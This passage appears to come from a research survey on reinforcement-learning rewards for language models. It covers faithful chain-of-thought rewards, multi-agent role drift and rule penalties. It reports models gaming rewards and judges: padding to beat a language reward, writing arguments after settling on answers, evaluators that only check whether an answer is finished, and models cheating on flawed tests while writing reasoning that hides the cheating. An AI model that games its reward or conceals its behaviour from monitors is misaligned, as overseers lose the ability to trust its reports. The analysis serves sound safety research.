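Kancheti and colleagues judge consistency and the accuracy of statements only in attempts that reach the right answer. Otherwise, a model could meet these standards with coherent but wrong answers. For example, a model that argued for "lamp" and answered "lamp" to every question would never contradict itself.

The rewards that Yu and colleagues added have no such restriction. At a weight of 1.0, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns as much as a right answer without it. Accuracy held up anyway, perhaps because clear reasoning and correct answers seldom conflicted on their tasks.

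Huang and colleagues found that a small reward for consistent wrong answers may improve accuracy. They gave 1 point when both choices were right and varied the reward for choosing the same wrong answer twice. On one video test, accuracy was 64.3% when that reward was zero, 65.6% when it was 0.3 points and 62.9% when it was 0.5. The differences are small, but a large reward for consistent errors seems risky.

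Applying the standards only to correct answers puts no direct pressure on wrong ones, where readers most need honest reasoning. Even so, consistency between reasoning and answer seems to carry over to wrong answers. About a third of the answers from Faithful GRPO were wrong, and 1.7% of all answers contradicted their reasoning. Even if all those contradictions occurred in wrong answers, they would affect only about 5% of them.

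### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek's reward for using words in the target language is much less demanding, since it doesn't measure whether the answer depends on those words. The claim that it slightly reduced performance is based on a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward, but used language consistently when trained with it. Mathematics accuracy was about the same either way, and programming accuracy was slightly lower with the reward. The paper gives these results as curves, without exact figures, and doesn't report a version of R1 itself trained without the reward.

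Experiments that force an already trained model to use one language have produced larger effects, in both directions. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that restricting a model to Chinese cut its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by 5.6 points but improved its results on a set of Chinese exam questions. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the strategy that made models comply almost perfectly with the required language was also the least accurate of those tested. But *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy.

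The type of question probably explains some of this. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning in the language of the question hurt performance on tasks that need a lot of reasoning but helped on tasks about culture. The language matters too, because models reason better in languages that were common in their training data. Training a model to reason in a required language may also do less harm than forcing it to, since training gives it time to learn to solve problems in that language.

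The language reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a model could still exploit it. If 10 words in a 100-word text are in the wrong language, the score is 90%. Adding 100 words of padding in the right language raises it to 95% without making the text easier to follow.

### How much depends on the judge

Better scores on written reasoning are most convincing when they come from a test that was not used in training. The sufficiency results are weak by this standard. In the study by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward and the final score. A second verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with it almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), but this comparison apparently used reasoning from outcome-only training, where exploiting the first verifier's quirks could not raise the model's reward. Because a model could score well by copying the question into its reasoning, the team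 also removed any paraphrase of the question and scored the texts again, and the improvement remained.

Causal importance doesn't require a judge, because it uses the model's own probabilities. But as the multiplication example shows, a model can still exploit it by putting off the decisive step until the end to raise its score.

Kancheti and colleagues used a Qwen model as the judge for training and GPT-5.4 as the judge for testing, so the improvement is unlikely to reflect a quirk of the Qwen judge. But both judges checked whether the answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning. A model could pass by settling on an answer first and then writing an argument for it. In one sample, the trained model counts three giraffes in a picture and then confirms that number in every sentence that follows. Measuring causal importance would show whether any of those sentences affected the answer. The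 researchers also promise a comparison of their judge with human ratings, but the appendix they refer to compares two language models marking final answers as right or wrong.

The size of the improvement in the shuffling experiment depended heavily on the test. On one video test, the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose from 49.8% under ordinary GRPO to 74.6% under the new method. Huang and colleagues had trained the model on exactly this property. The share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to match the reasoning rose only from 79.7% to 82.8%. Human experts checked 50 answers from each model and found 41 consistent under ordinary GRPO and 43 under the new method.

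Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem directly in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure of faithfulness, and trained models to prefer the highest-scoring one, in some runs by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one. They compared four measures, each of which involves altering the reasoning and checking the effect on the answer. The alterations were cutting the text short, much as causal importance does, inserting a mistake, rewording the text, and replacing it with meaningless symbols.

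Training on one measure improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, which is more than the 36 expected by chance but far from reliable. Training models to respond to inserted mistakes made them less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that learning to react to changes in the text can make models worse at ignoring changes that don't affect its meaning. Accuracy rose on the science questions and barely changed on the logic questions, so the main weakness was the unreliable transfer between measures rather than a loss of accuracy.

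Longer training would also give models more time to exploit a judge. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It did use one to reward helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run in which that reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The company therefore limited such rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. Accuracy didn't collapse in this way during Faithful GRPO's 1,000 steps with a learned judge, but Kancheti and colleagues don't report results after several thousand steps.

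### From short puzzles to large models

The models that these teams trained for faithful or consistent reasoning had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote short texts. Yu's team and Kancheti's team both limited each text to about 1,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per attempt and later 65,536.

Long reasoning makes causal importance harder to use as a reward. R1-Zero learned to go back over its work, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. A model that finds an answer early and then checks it thoroughly scores low on causal importance, so rewarding that measure could discourage checking. Sufficiency doesn't have this drawback, but the verifier has to be able to follow the reasoning, which becomes harder to guarantee as the trained model gets stronger.

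Larger models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The outcome reward kept the written reasoning from drifting on tasks where the 3-billion-parameter model needed it. A stronger model may solve some of those tasks directly, and the reward would then no longer prevent that drift.

Yu and colleagues report mixed results for other model sizes. The model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. With 7 billion parameters, sufficiency generally improved during training, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. A chain of thought can therefore become clear enough for someone else to follow while having almost no effect on the model's answer. A reviewer would find this harder to notice than a chain of thought consisting of the words "reasoning process here".

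## Agents that share a task: when leaving a role helps and when it harms

When separate agents share a task, one can take over another's work, or they can divide the work in a way the designer didn't intend. Sutton's argument is a reason to let them, because the training score may favour a better arrangement than the designer's. That works only if training finds the better arrangement, and in experiments with translators, mathematics agents and evaluators, it sometimes didn't.

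### Two translators and their private English

The problem is older than today's language models. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two small translation models, one that turned French into English and another that turned that English into German. They first taught both models to translate, mainly from transcripts of talks, and then trained them together on photo captions. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption, so the reward didn't depend on whether the first model wrote good English.

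The English soon decayed, which the paper calls *language drift*. For "a child sitting on a rock formation", one message began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", yet the second model still produced the correct German. "Child" appeared in 35 of the reference captions used for checking, and the model writing the English used "punk" for 15 of them. No training data linked the two words, so the new meaning arose between the two models. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) also describes language drift. One training method produced "two children dig holes in the planplanplan", while the paper's own method produced "two children dig holes in the earth".

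Lee and colleagues added two terms to the first model's reward. The fluency term rose when a separate English language model assigned the message a higher probability. The photo term rose when an image-search model could match the message to the photo the caption described. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English message | Final German |
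|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, no added terms | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Photo term only | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Fluency term only | 21.6 to 25.1 | 26.9 to 27.7 |
| Both terms | 23.7 to 26.2 | 27.8 to 28.1 |
| One model, French straight to German | none | 30.7 |

The ranges cover four fluency models trained on different text. Letting the first model drift raised the German score by 2.1 points over leaving it frozen. Training it with both terms raised the score by about 5.5 points, so the system that kept closer to its roles was also more accurate here.

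A penalty can't raise the best attainable reward, so the unconstrained pair probably hadn't reached it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added terms confine the messages to a smaller and more stable set. The second model already understood English, so it presumably learned faster from a partner that kept writing it. Some of the gain could instead come from extra knowledge, since several of the fluency models had been trained on photo captions. But even the one trained only on Wikipedia raised the German score to 26.9.

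Fluency alone did not fully measure whether an agent kept to its role. One message from an agent trained with only the fluency term described an old man "in a jacket", omitting that the jacket was black, and ended in stray quotation marks. Such messages were worse translations than those from agents trained with both terms, but the fluency model scored them slightly higher.

The last row supports a different version of Sutton's argument. A single model trained directly from French to German beat every pair, so a designer who wanted only German should have dropped the English step. A pair whose English was allowed to decay still needed two stages but no longer produced a readable message.

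### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. The agents take turns, and both use the same model with different prompts. In the original training method, every turn receives the same outcome reward.

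The team measured each agent's contribution by hiding one turn from the model and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The agent copied or summarised the planning agent's messages, or left its turn blank, while the planning agent did nearly all the work.

These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

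| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Pair trained on the outcome reward | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent trained on the outcome reward | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Pair after the team's changes | 58.43 | 62.49 |

The smaller pair scored 1.7 points higher than its untrained version, and the harm from losing a role is visible only when the pair is compared with the other systems. A pair in which one agent does everything should in principle be able to match a single agent, but this one scored 3.1 points lower. Its training was also unstable, and its reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps.

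### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training formula. To stop long conversations from dominating an update, it averages over the turns in each attempt:

$$\text{update from one attempt} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{contribution of turn } t)$$

Suppose two attempts reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, and both score 0.6 above the group's average. Each turn gets a weight of 0.3 in the short attempt but 0.1 in the long one. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied turns were shorter, so each of their turns received more reinforcement when the answer was right.

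This explanation is incomplete, because the division also makes the penalty per turn larger in shorter attempts. If both attempts are wrong and score 0.6 below average, each turn gets −0.3 in the short attempt and −0.1 in the long one. The paper says that the shorter attempt "is penalized less", but its formula implies the opposite. If one choice at a turn leads to a short conversation and another to a long one, and both are equally likely to succeed, the rewards and penalties for each choice cancel out on average, so the division favours neither.

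In this simple case, the division affects only how fast the agent learns from each choice. Blank turns would become more common only if attempts containing them succeeded slightly more often than attempts without them. This is plausible because the planning agent is the same model and can do the calculations itself.

The team's first change was to remove the division. The second was a bonus for turns that influence what follows. If $s$ is a turn and $s'$ the next one, its influence is

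$$\log p(s' \mid \text{history with } s) - \log p(s' \mid \text{history without } s)$$

averaged over turns with nearly the same meaning in other attempts. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would reward turns for having no influence, so this is presumably a misprint.) The training score for a turn adds 0.1 times this influence, after rescaling, to the outcome score.

The third change lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. The agent earns a reward if ignoring those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. It first had to learn the restart command from worked examples, so the improved pair also had training data that the original pair lacked.

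The team removed each change in turn and reported results for the smaller model on four of the benchmarks. Averaging the four gives:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pair with all three changes | 50.0 |
| Without the restart reward | 47.2 |
| Single agent | 46.2 |
| Without the fix to the division | 45.0 |
| Without the influence bonus | 43.6 |
| Original trained pair | 41.0 |

Removing the bonus lowered the score by 6.4 points, more than removing either of the other two changes. The losses from removing each change separately add up to 14.3 points, but all three changes together gained only 9.1, so the changes depend on one another. The pair outscored a single agent only when it had both the bonus and the fix. The results are too noisy to show which of those two matters more, because a single question moves the score by 3.3 points on one of these benchmarks and by 2.5 on another.

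The bonus depends on how much influence a turn has, not on whether the agent keeps to its role. A turn with less influence than average loses some of its score, which discourages blank replies. But a planning agent that carries out the whole calculation also has great influence, so the bonus would reward it for doing the other agent's job. It would also reward a mistake that sends the next turn in the wrong direction. Both agents' influence grew during training with the changes, which shows that both were contributing, but not that one was still planning and the other calculating.

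### An evaluator that looks for unfinished answers

In the next case, an agent left its assigned role and the system improved. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained a generator that answers a question and an evaluator that judges the answer and writes a critique. If the evaluator rejects an answer, the generator tries again. On mathematics problems, it gets at most three attempts of up to 5,120 tokens each. Both agents receive the outcome reward, and in the most successful version each has its own trainable weights.

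To find out whether training the agents together helped, the team also trained a single model to answer alone and then placed it in both roles. These are the accuracies on 1,412 mathematics problems:

| System | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 11.3% | 28.7% | 48.2% |
| Single trained model, one attempt | 31.4% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Single trained model in both roles | 32.8% | 48.4% | 71.9% |
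| Pair trained together | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% |

On programming tasks, the pair trained together also did better at the two smaller sizes, but at the largest size it scored 30.3%, while the single model in both roles scored 39.3%. None of the other workflows the team tested clearly beat a single trained model placed in the same structure.

The evaluator's first verdicts on wrong answers to the mathematics problems show what it had learned:

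| Verdict | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: rejected finished wrong answers | 114 of 1,259 | 22 of 987 | 464 of 692 |
| Trained: rejected finished wrong answers | 3 of 16 | 2 of 99 | 1 of 11 |
| Trained: rejected unfinished wrong answers | 1,257 of 1,257 | 683 of 756 | 837 of 837 |

After training, the evaluator sent back nearly every answer that hit the length limit and accepted nearly every finished answer. The first two rows exaggerate how much its judgement worsened, because the answers it judged had also changed. At the largest size, only 11 finished answers were wrong, compared with 692 before training, and those 11 may have been unusually convincing.

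Training had changed the generator too, so that it completed a first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right. At the largest size, 98% of its finished first attempts were correct, up from 49% before training. The remaining 60% of first attempts ran out of space, and the generator solved 503 of those 838 problems in later turns. The evaluator therefore only had to notice whether the text had an ending to separate likely right answers from doubtful ones.

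A program can do that without a language model. Zeng and colleagues replaced the trained evaluator with a fixed rule that asks for another attempt whenever the last one hits the limit, and compared several ways of using the extra attempts:

| System | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator and evaluator | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Trained generator, fixed rule | 34.3% | 60.4% | 74.9% |
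| Trained generator, evaluator's text, every attempt rejected | 38.3% | 58.3% | 75.6% |
| Single trained model, fixed rule | 33.3% | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Single trained model, one attempt of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6% | 56.4% | 76.3% |

At the two larger sizes, the fixed rule did about as well as the evaluator, and chance could explain the differences. Even rejecting every first and second attempt did not reduce accuracy, although it used more tokens.

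At the smallest size, the rule scored 5.2 points lower, which suggests that the evaluator contributed more than its verdict. The pair solved 408 problems after a wrong first attempt, and in 344 of them the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did. The small evaluator had become a second problem-solver, much like the Decomposer that planted answers for its Solver. Keeping the evaluator's text but letting the fixed rule decide when to stop brought accuracy back up from 34.3% to 37.4%.

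The last row of the table weakens the case for this new division of labour. A single model with a length limit three times as high for one answer matched the pair to within about a point at the two larger sizes, and at the largest it used fewer than half as many tokens per problem. So the pair's strategy was mostly a way round the length limit. With the limit raised, only about 1% of the single model's answers were unfinished, which would have left almost no such answers for a trained evaluator to spot.

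Zeng and colleagues ran each setting only once and chose the best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results, so small differences are weak evidence. On mathematics, the pair beat the single model playing both roles by 3.3 to 9.1 points, and the lead was statistically significant at each model size in the team's own tests.

### Simpler roles that brought no advantage

In the same experiments, some roles shrank without helping the system. In one workflow, three voters answer a question separately and an aggregator selects or combines their answers. At the largest size, the trained aggregator followed a two-to-one majority in 294 of 317 cases. When one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, it chose the correct answer in 5 of 24 cases, compared with 14 of 52 before training.

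In another workflow, an agent read three workers' solutions and then wrote the final answer. When it wrote only an answer, it returned the workers' most common answer in 519 of 523 cases.

Both workflows became more accurate with training. But at the largest size, the voting system reached 68.1%, compared with 71.0% when a single trained model filled every role. The workers' system reached 67.9%, compared with 76.1% for the single model. The final agents had learned sensible rules for handling the answers they received. The gap came from the voters and workers, which ended up less accurate than a model trained to answer alone.

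The shared reward may cause some of this, since a voter earns it even for a wrong answer if the final answer is right. But rewarding each voter for its own answer didn't eliminate the gap, so the shared reward can't be the whole explanation.

### What else decides the division of labour

Those who argue that training should determine each agent's role assume that this assigns roles on merit. In the mathematics pair, dividing by the number of turns affected the result. Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect when all the agents shared one set of trainable weights.

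Their formula averages each output's contribution over its own tokens, so a short verdict counts as much as a long solution, and each of the verdict's tokens counts for more. In the shared version of the 1.7-billion-parameter pair, the evaluator wrote half of the outputs but accounted for 79% to 95% of the gradient, the signal that determines how the weights change. The generator learned slowly. At the largest size, the shared pair reached 65.8%, compared with 75.2% for the pair with separate weights.

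The team tested the explanation on the voting workflow by giving longer outputs more weight. The shared model then made 90% of its gain in 136 training steps instead of 281, and reached about the same peak as separate models. Like them, it also tended to lose accuracy later in training. The averaging method therefore affected which agent learned, how fast it learned and whether the gain lasted.

According to Zhang's survey, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, initially gave its coordinating agent extra rewards for running other agents in parallel and for having them finish their work. It reduced both rewards to zero during training, so eventually only the result of the task counted. The agent therefore had a reason to try delegating before it was good at it, but no lasting reason to delegate when that didn't help. Moonshot hasn't published the schedule for reducing the rewards,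 or enough comparisons to show how much this approach contributed to accuracy. It also froze the other agents' weights, so only the coordinating agent could adapt.

### A penalty for software agents that swap roles

In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to enforce roles directly, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They used ChatDev, in which language models play the staff of a software company. A chief executive and a chief product officer discuss what a program should do, and they often stray into each other's responsibilities. The team fine-tuned models on conversations in which both kept to their roles.

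They added a penalty based on the similarity $s_{ij}$ between agent $i$'s messages and the description of role $j$. A softmax function turns the similarities into shares that sum to 1, and the penalty for each agent is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how sharply the shares differ. If an agent's own role gets a share of 50%, the penalty is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11. The team also computed a "role clarity" score from the same shares, with 1 as the maximum.

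The next table compares this penalty with fine-tuning on the same conversations without it. Overstepping is the share of 500 test conversations in which an agent crossed a role boundary at least once.

| Training | Overstepping, Qwen | Overstepping, Llama | Clarity, Qwen | Clarity, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 43.4% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Imitation only | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
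| Imitation and penalty | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Nearly all of the reduction in Qwen's overstepping came from good examples. The penalty reduced it by a further 2.2 points, or 11 conversations, which could easily be chance. The penalty also greatly raised the clarity score, but that is the score it trained the model to raise. The team computes the similarity from numerical representations of the messages, which the model being trained produces itself. The model can therefore raise its score by representing its messages differently, without changing what it writes.

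Zhou and colleagues then had the fine-tuned models write software and scored the programs on how complete they were, whether they compiled, and how well they fit the request. The average score rose from 67.7% to 69.1% for Qwen and from 61.7% to 67.6% for Llama. They compared these models only with untuned ones, so the gains can't be credited to the penalty. Llama had also learned from conversations that Qwen produced, and might have picked up useful habits unrelated to roles.

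Qwen's results on these software tasks suggest that overstepping had done little damage. The rate of overstepping fell from 81.3% to 15.5%, but quality rose by only 1.4 points and the share of programs that compiled fell from 97.1% to 95.6%. An agent playing the chief product officer may break the rules of the simulated company by making a decision reserved for the chief executive, without making the program worse.

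### When to keep the role

These cases differ in whether breaking the role is the more accurate route and whether anyone needs the role outside the training task. For the translators and the mathematics pair, the systems with more active or better-behaved components were also more accurate, so a developer would gain by supporting the roles even if nobody read the messages between the agents. In contrast, the Decomposer broke its role by planting answers, which made its system more accurate.

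It is harder to tell whether the evaluator's departure from its role helped or harmed accuracy, because nobody has trained a version that had to judge finished answers correctly. The single model that played both roles is a weak substitute for that version because it was never trained as an evaluator. Adding a reward for correct verdicts and measuring the pair's final accuracy would show how keeping the evaluator in its intended role affects accuracy.

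Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on where else the evaluator will be used. Its narrow skill is enough within the trained pair, but a developer who reused it to check another model's finished answers would have little reason to trust it. It accepted 10 of 11 finished wrong answers at the largest size and 97 of 99 at the middle size. The drifted English has the same weakness, because the original partner learned to read "punk" as "child", but a person or a different translator would not.

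If a role isn't needed elsewhere, a pair that keeps its roles should often be compared with a system without roles, trained on the same data with the same computing budget. In that comparison, the English step lowered the translators' scores by at least 2.6 points, and at the two larger sizes the evaluator added little that a longer answer couldn't provide. The mathematics pair did beat a single agent, by 3.4 points at the smaller size and 4.4 at the larger, but only after the team changed the training so that the second agent did some work.

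## When the penalty itself creates a shortcut

The penalty on ChatDev's simulated staff greatly raised their role clarity score but hardly changed how often they overstepped their roles. Training reduces a penalty through whichever change is easiest, which may have little to do with the role. In other experiments, models stopped acting, or kept writing like the model they started from while behaving quite differently.

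### Doing nothing

An agent can avoid a penalty for breaking rules about actions by taking no actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested training with a penalty as the only signal. Li works at Pine AI, which builds agents that make phone calls and deal with customer service for users.

Li and Shi trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof. In one version, the model lost points for every rejected step and gained nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. They call this the *inaction trap*, because the surest way to avoid rejected steps is to attempt none.

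Suppose the model makes four attempts at a theorem. Each attempt loses 0.1 points per rejected step and, if there is an outcome reward, earns 1 point for a finished proof. The last two columns show each attempt's score minus the group's average.

| Attempt | Rejected steps | Proof finished? | Penalty alone | Penalty and outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | no | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| B | 4 | yes | −0.10 | +0.65 |
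| C | 2 | no | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| D | 0 (wrote nothing) | no | +0.30 | +0.05 |

With the penalty alone, the update makes B, the only successful attempt, less likely and favours the empty attempt most. Adding the outcome reward reverses this, but only because B succeeded. If B had failed too, the last two columns would be identical.

Li and Shi express this through the variance (the spread) of scores within a group. If $O$ is the outcome reward and $\Phi$ is the score for the process, with weight β, then

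$$\text{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When every attempt in a group fails, $O$ doesn't vary, so only the middle term remains and the penalty alone determines which attempts become more likely. Such groups can be common. On one set of file-handling tasks, a model trained with only an outcome reward learned nothing from 65% of its training steps, because every attempt had failed with the same score.

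The middle term is also the only one left when every attempt succeeds, but the penalty is much safer then, because the attempt with the fewest violations has also succeeded. That is a reason to count process scores only in successful attempts, as Kancheti and colleagues did with their standards for written reasoning. In the theorem experiment, the most consistent results of the five signals tested came from a credit for progress that counted only if the model finished the proof. Combining the penalty with a credit for good steps was much less reliable, collapsing in two runs and reaching 100% success in the third.

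### What a harmless rule costs

Li and Shi focus mainly on rules that don't affect whether a task succeeds, such as checking a precondition before acting. Suppose that breaking a rule raises the chance of success by Δ and incurs a penalty of λ. Breaking it then increases expected reward only if Δ is greater than λ. If Δ is zero, any penalty is enough in principle, and the system loses no accuracy, since it can obey the rule and still earn the highest possible reward. The Decomposer's situation was the opposite, because its system gained most of its accuracy from planted answers.

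Li and Shi call their rules "outcome-neutral", but some of their examples don't fit that description. They also say that breaking the rules often raises apparent success. An agent that phones outside business hours or skips a bank's authentication may well settle more disputes. Enforcing such a rule reduces apparent success, however well the developer designs the penalty.

Li and Shi first tested the idea on simulated system administration and customer service, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Models trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, almost every episode was free of violations and success remained high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These models took about as many actions as before, so they had not fallen into the inaction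 trap. Li and Shi say the method did not reduce success, but they show these results in a chart without exact figures, so a small drop is hard to rule out.

They also used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a real computer system. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. These are averages over five runs of a model with 4 billion parameters:

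| Measure | Outcome reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The agent did more and committed fewer violations, about one for every 20 productive actions instead of roughly one for each. But the effect on accuracy is unclear. Based on the reported spread between runs, a 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of about 12.5 points to a gain of about 7.5. A loss at the lower end would mean the agent no longer succeeded at all. Li and Shi acknowledge that the success rate was too close to zero and that the test needs repeating with a more capable model.

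A less prominent experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of how much penalties can reduce performance. The task was airline customer service, where success depends on working out which permitted change a customer wants. Over 20 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone, but from 0.10 to 0.35 with added rules against invalid bookings and payments. Li and Shi stress that the best steps with these rules nearly matched the best without them, but the rules did worse on average.

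General rules such as "confirm before calling" did far more damage. The model stopped making the risky calls and fell into the inaction trap within a few training steps. Li and Shi attribute this to the rules having nothing to do with success, although that was also supposed to make a rule enforceable with little loss of accuracy. Both claims can be true. When a rule doesn't affect success, the model can obey it in some way without succeeding less often. But if the model rarely succeeds at the start, training may not find that way, because refusing to act is much easier to learn than handling a booking correctly.

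### Rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi recommend penalising only actions that a program can recognise. A penalty for lack of progress is risky because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. They also recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive to act and pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the model has a behaviour to move towards.

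Their fourth rule is that the action that earns credit must be hard to fake and that the compliant action must occur during training. In their view, the first requirement rules out relying on another model's opinion. To ensure the second, they supply a few scripted demonstrations. In one test, an agent could write to a protected file only after reading a second file and requesting access. The original model never read the second file, even with the rule in its prompt, so a credit for reading it had nothing to reinforce. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended at zero success, while a single demonstration raised success on new tasks to 100%.

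A credit can itself create a shortcut. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software, with credits for running tests and editing code, and penalties for repeating failed commands and leaving edits untested. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, and the penalised behaviours became rarer. The model still fixed essentially no bugs, so a developer who looked only at the process scores would wrongly think the training had gone well. Li and Shi describe the model as working "like a disciplined engineer", but they concede that part of the improvement follows directly from rewarding productive actions.

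The near-zero violation rates on the simulated tasks come from the full method, which combines the penalty with credits and demonstrations, and phases out the process scores once the model complies. Leaving out the credits and demonstrations made the results unreliable. Li and Shi don't report a version with demonstrations and no penalty, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

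### Writing like the reference model

A KL penalty discourages text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, which can make a model's chain of thought stop matching its behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed this unexpectedly while reading training records and investigated it further in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*.

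Researchers trained open models on programming problems whose automatic tests had known weaknesses. In the prompt, they described these weaknesses and asked the model not to exploit them, but they based the reward on passing the tests. The models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems honestly, so cheating was almost the only way to earn reward. They learned to cheat both with and without the KL penalty.

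When trained without the penalty, Olmo-3-32B tended to describe the cheating in the reasoning it wrote before the code. Adding the penalty made its reasoning match the code much less often in all three seeds. The team also trained a Qwen model that also has 32 billion parameters, once without the penalty and once with it, and the share of reasoning that didn't match the code rose from about 70% to nearly 100%.

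The KL penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the training loss. It could have such a large effect for the same reason that a small penalty is enough to enforce a harmless rule. If cheating works equally well whatever the reasoning contains, the outcome reward doesn't push the model towards any particular text, so even a small penalty can determine what the model writes.

Suppose one text describes the cheating and another describes ordinary problem-solving, and the reference model's log-probability is 30 lower for the first. With the team's coefficient (β) of 0.02, a model that always writes the first text receives a penalty 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 larger than one that always writes the second. That difference is small compared with the 4 points for cheating successfully, but both texts receive those 4 points, so the penalty favours the second text.

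The outcome reward would protect the first text if the model had to work out in writing how to cheat. Yu and colleagues saw similar protection on tasks where training greatly improved accuracy. But the protection may be weak for capable models. Golechha and colleagues gave three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks with known weaknesses and didn't let them reason in writing. The models could still almost always find the weaknesses.

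The team favours the explanation that the penalty suppresses text the model would otherwise have written. To test this, they applied the penalty to the code but not the reasoning, which roughly halved the mismatch. The remaining half must have another cause, as must the 70% mismatch in the Qwen model trained without a penalty. The team suggests that Qwen's earlier training had taught it to write the kind of reasoning that goes with an honest solution.

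### Accurate reasoning about cheating

Golechha and colleagues also penalised the mismatch directly, subtracting 0.5 points whenever a language model judged that the reasoning didn't match the behaviour. The mismatch disappeared, according to that judge. The model kept cheating, since that still earned 4 points, but its reasoning now described what it was doing.

The same judge supplied the penalty and the final measurement, so the model may partly have learned what the judge accepts. The team raises this possibility and says it is unsure what else such training might do.

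They also found that models with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often on separate tests of alignment. This was true of the model trained without a KL penalty and the one trained with both the KL and mismatch penalties. Perhaps a model that repeatedly writes out a plan to cheat learns a more general lesson than one that cheats without comment. If so, a developer who makes the reasoning faithful without removing the opportunity to cheat may get a model that is easier to monitor but behaves worse. The readable reasoning helps only if someone acts on it, for instance by fixing the tests that the model cheats on.

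Golechha and colleagues don't know how far their findings apply to the largest models. The weaknesses were simple, and the same three could be exploited on every problem. Developers may remove most such weaknesses before training, and the leading companies don't say publicly whether they use a KL penalty. The researchers recommend that any company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning also disclose whether it uses a KL penalty.

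They use a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind to predict when pressure on reasoning will cause problems. The framework divides the reward into a part for the output and a part for the chain of thought. The two parts are "in-conflict" if reasoning that scores well can't also describe the computation that produces a rewarded output. Here the KL penalty created such a conflict, because text that resembles an honest solution doesn't describe cheating. The minimum standards in Faithful GRPO created much less conflict, because a model that answers a question about a picture by looking at it can describe exactly what it did and still meet every standard.

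The framework also suggests why a KL penalty can be harmless in one training run and damaging in another with the same coefficient. If the tests have no weaknesses, the reasoning the reference model would write is also the reasoning that earns the reward.

### Satisfying a learned judge

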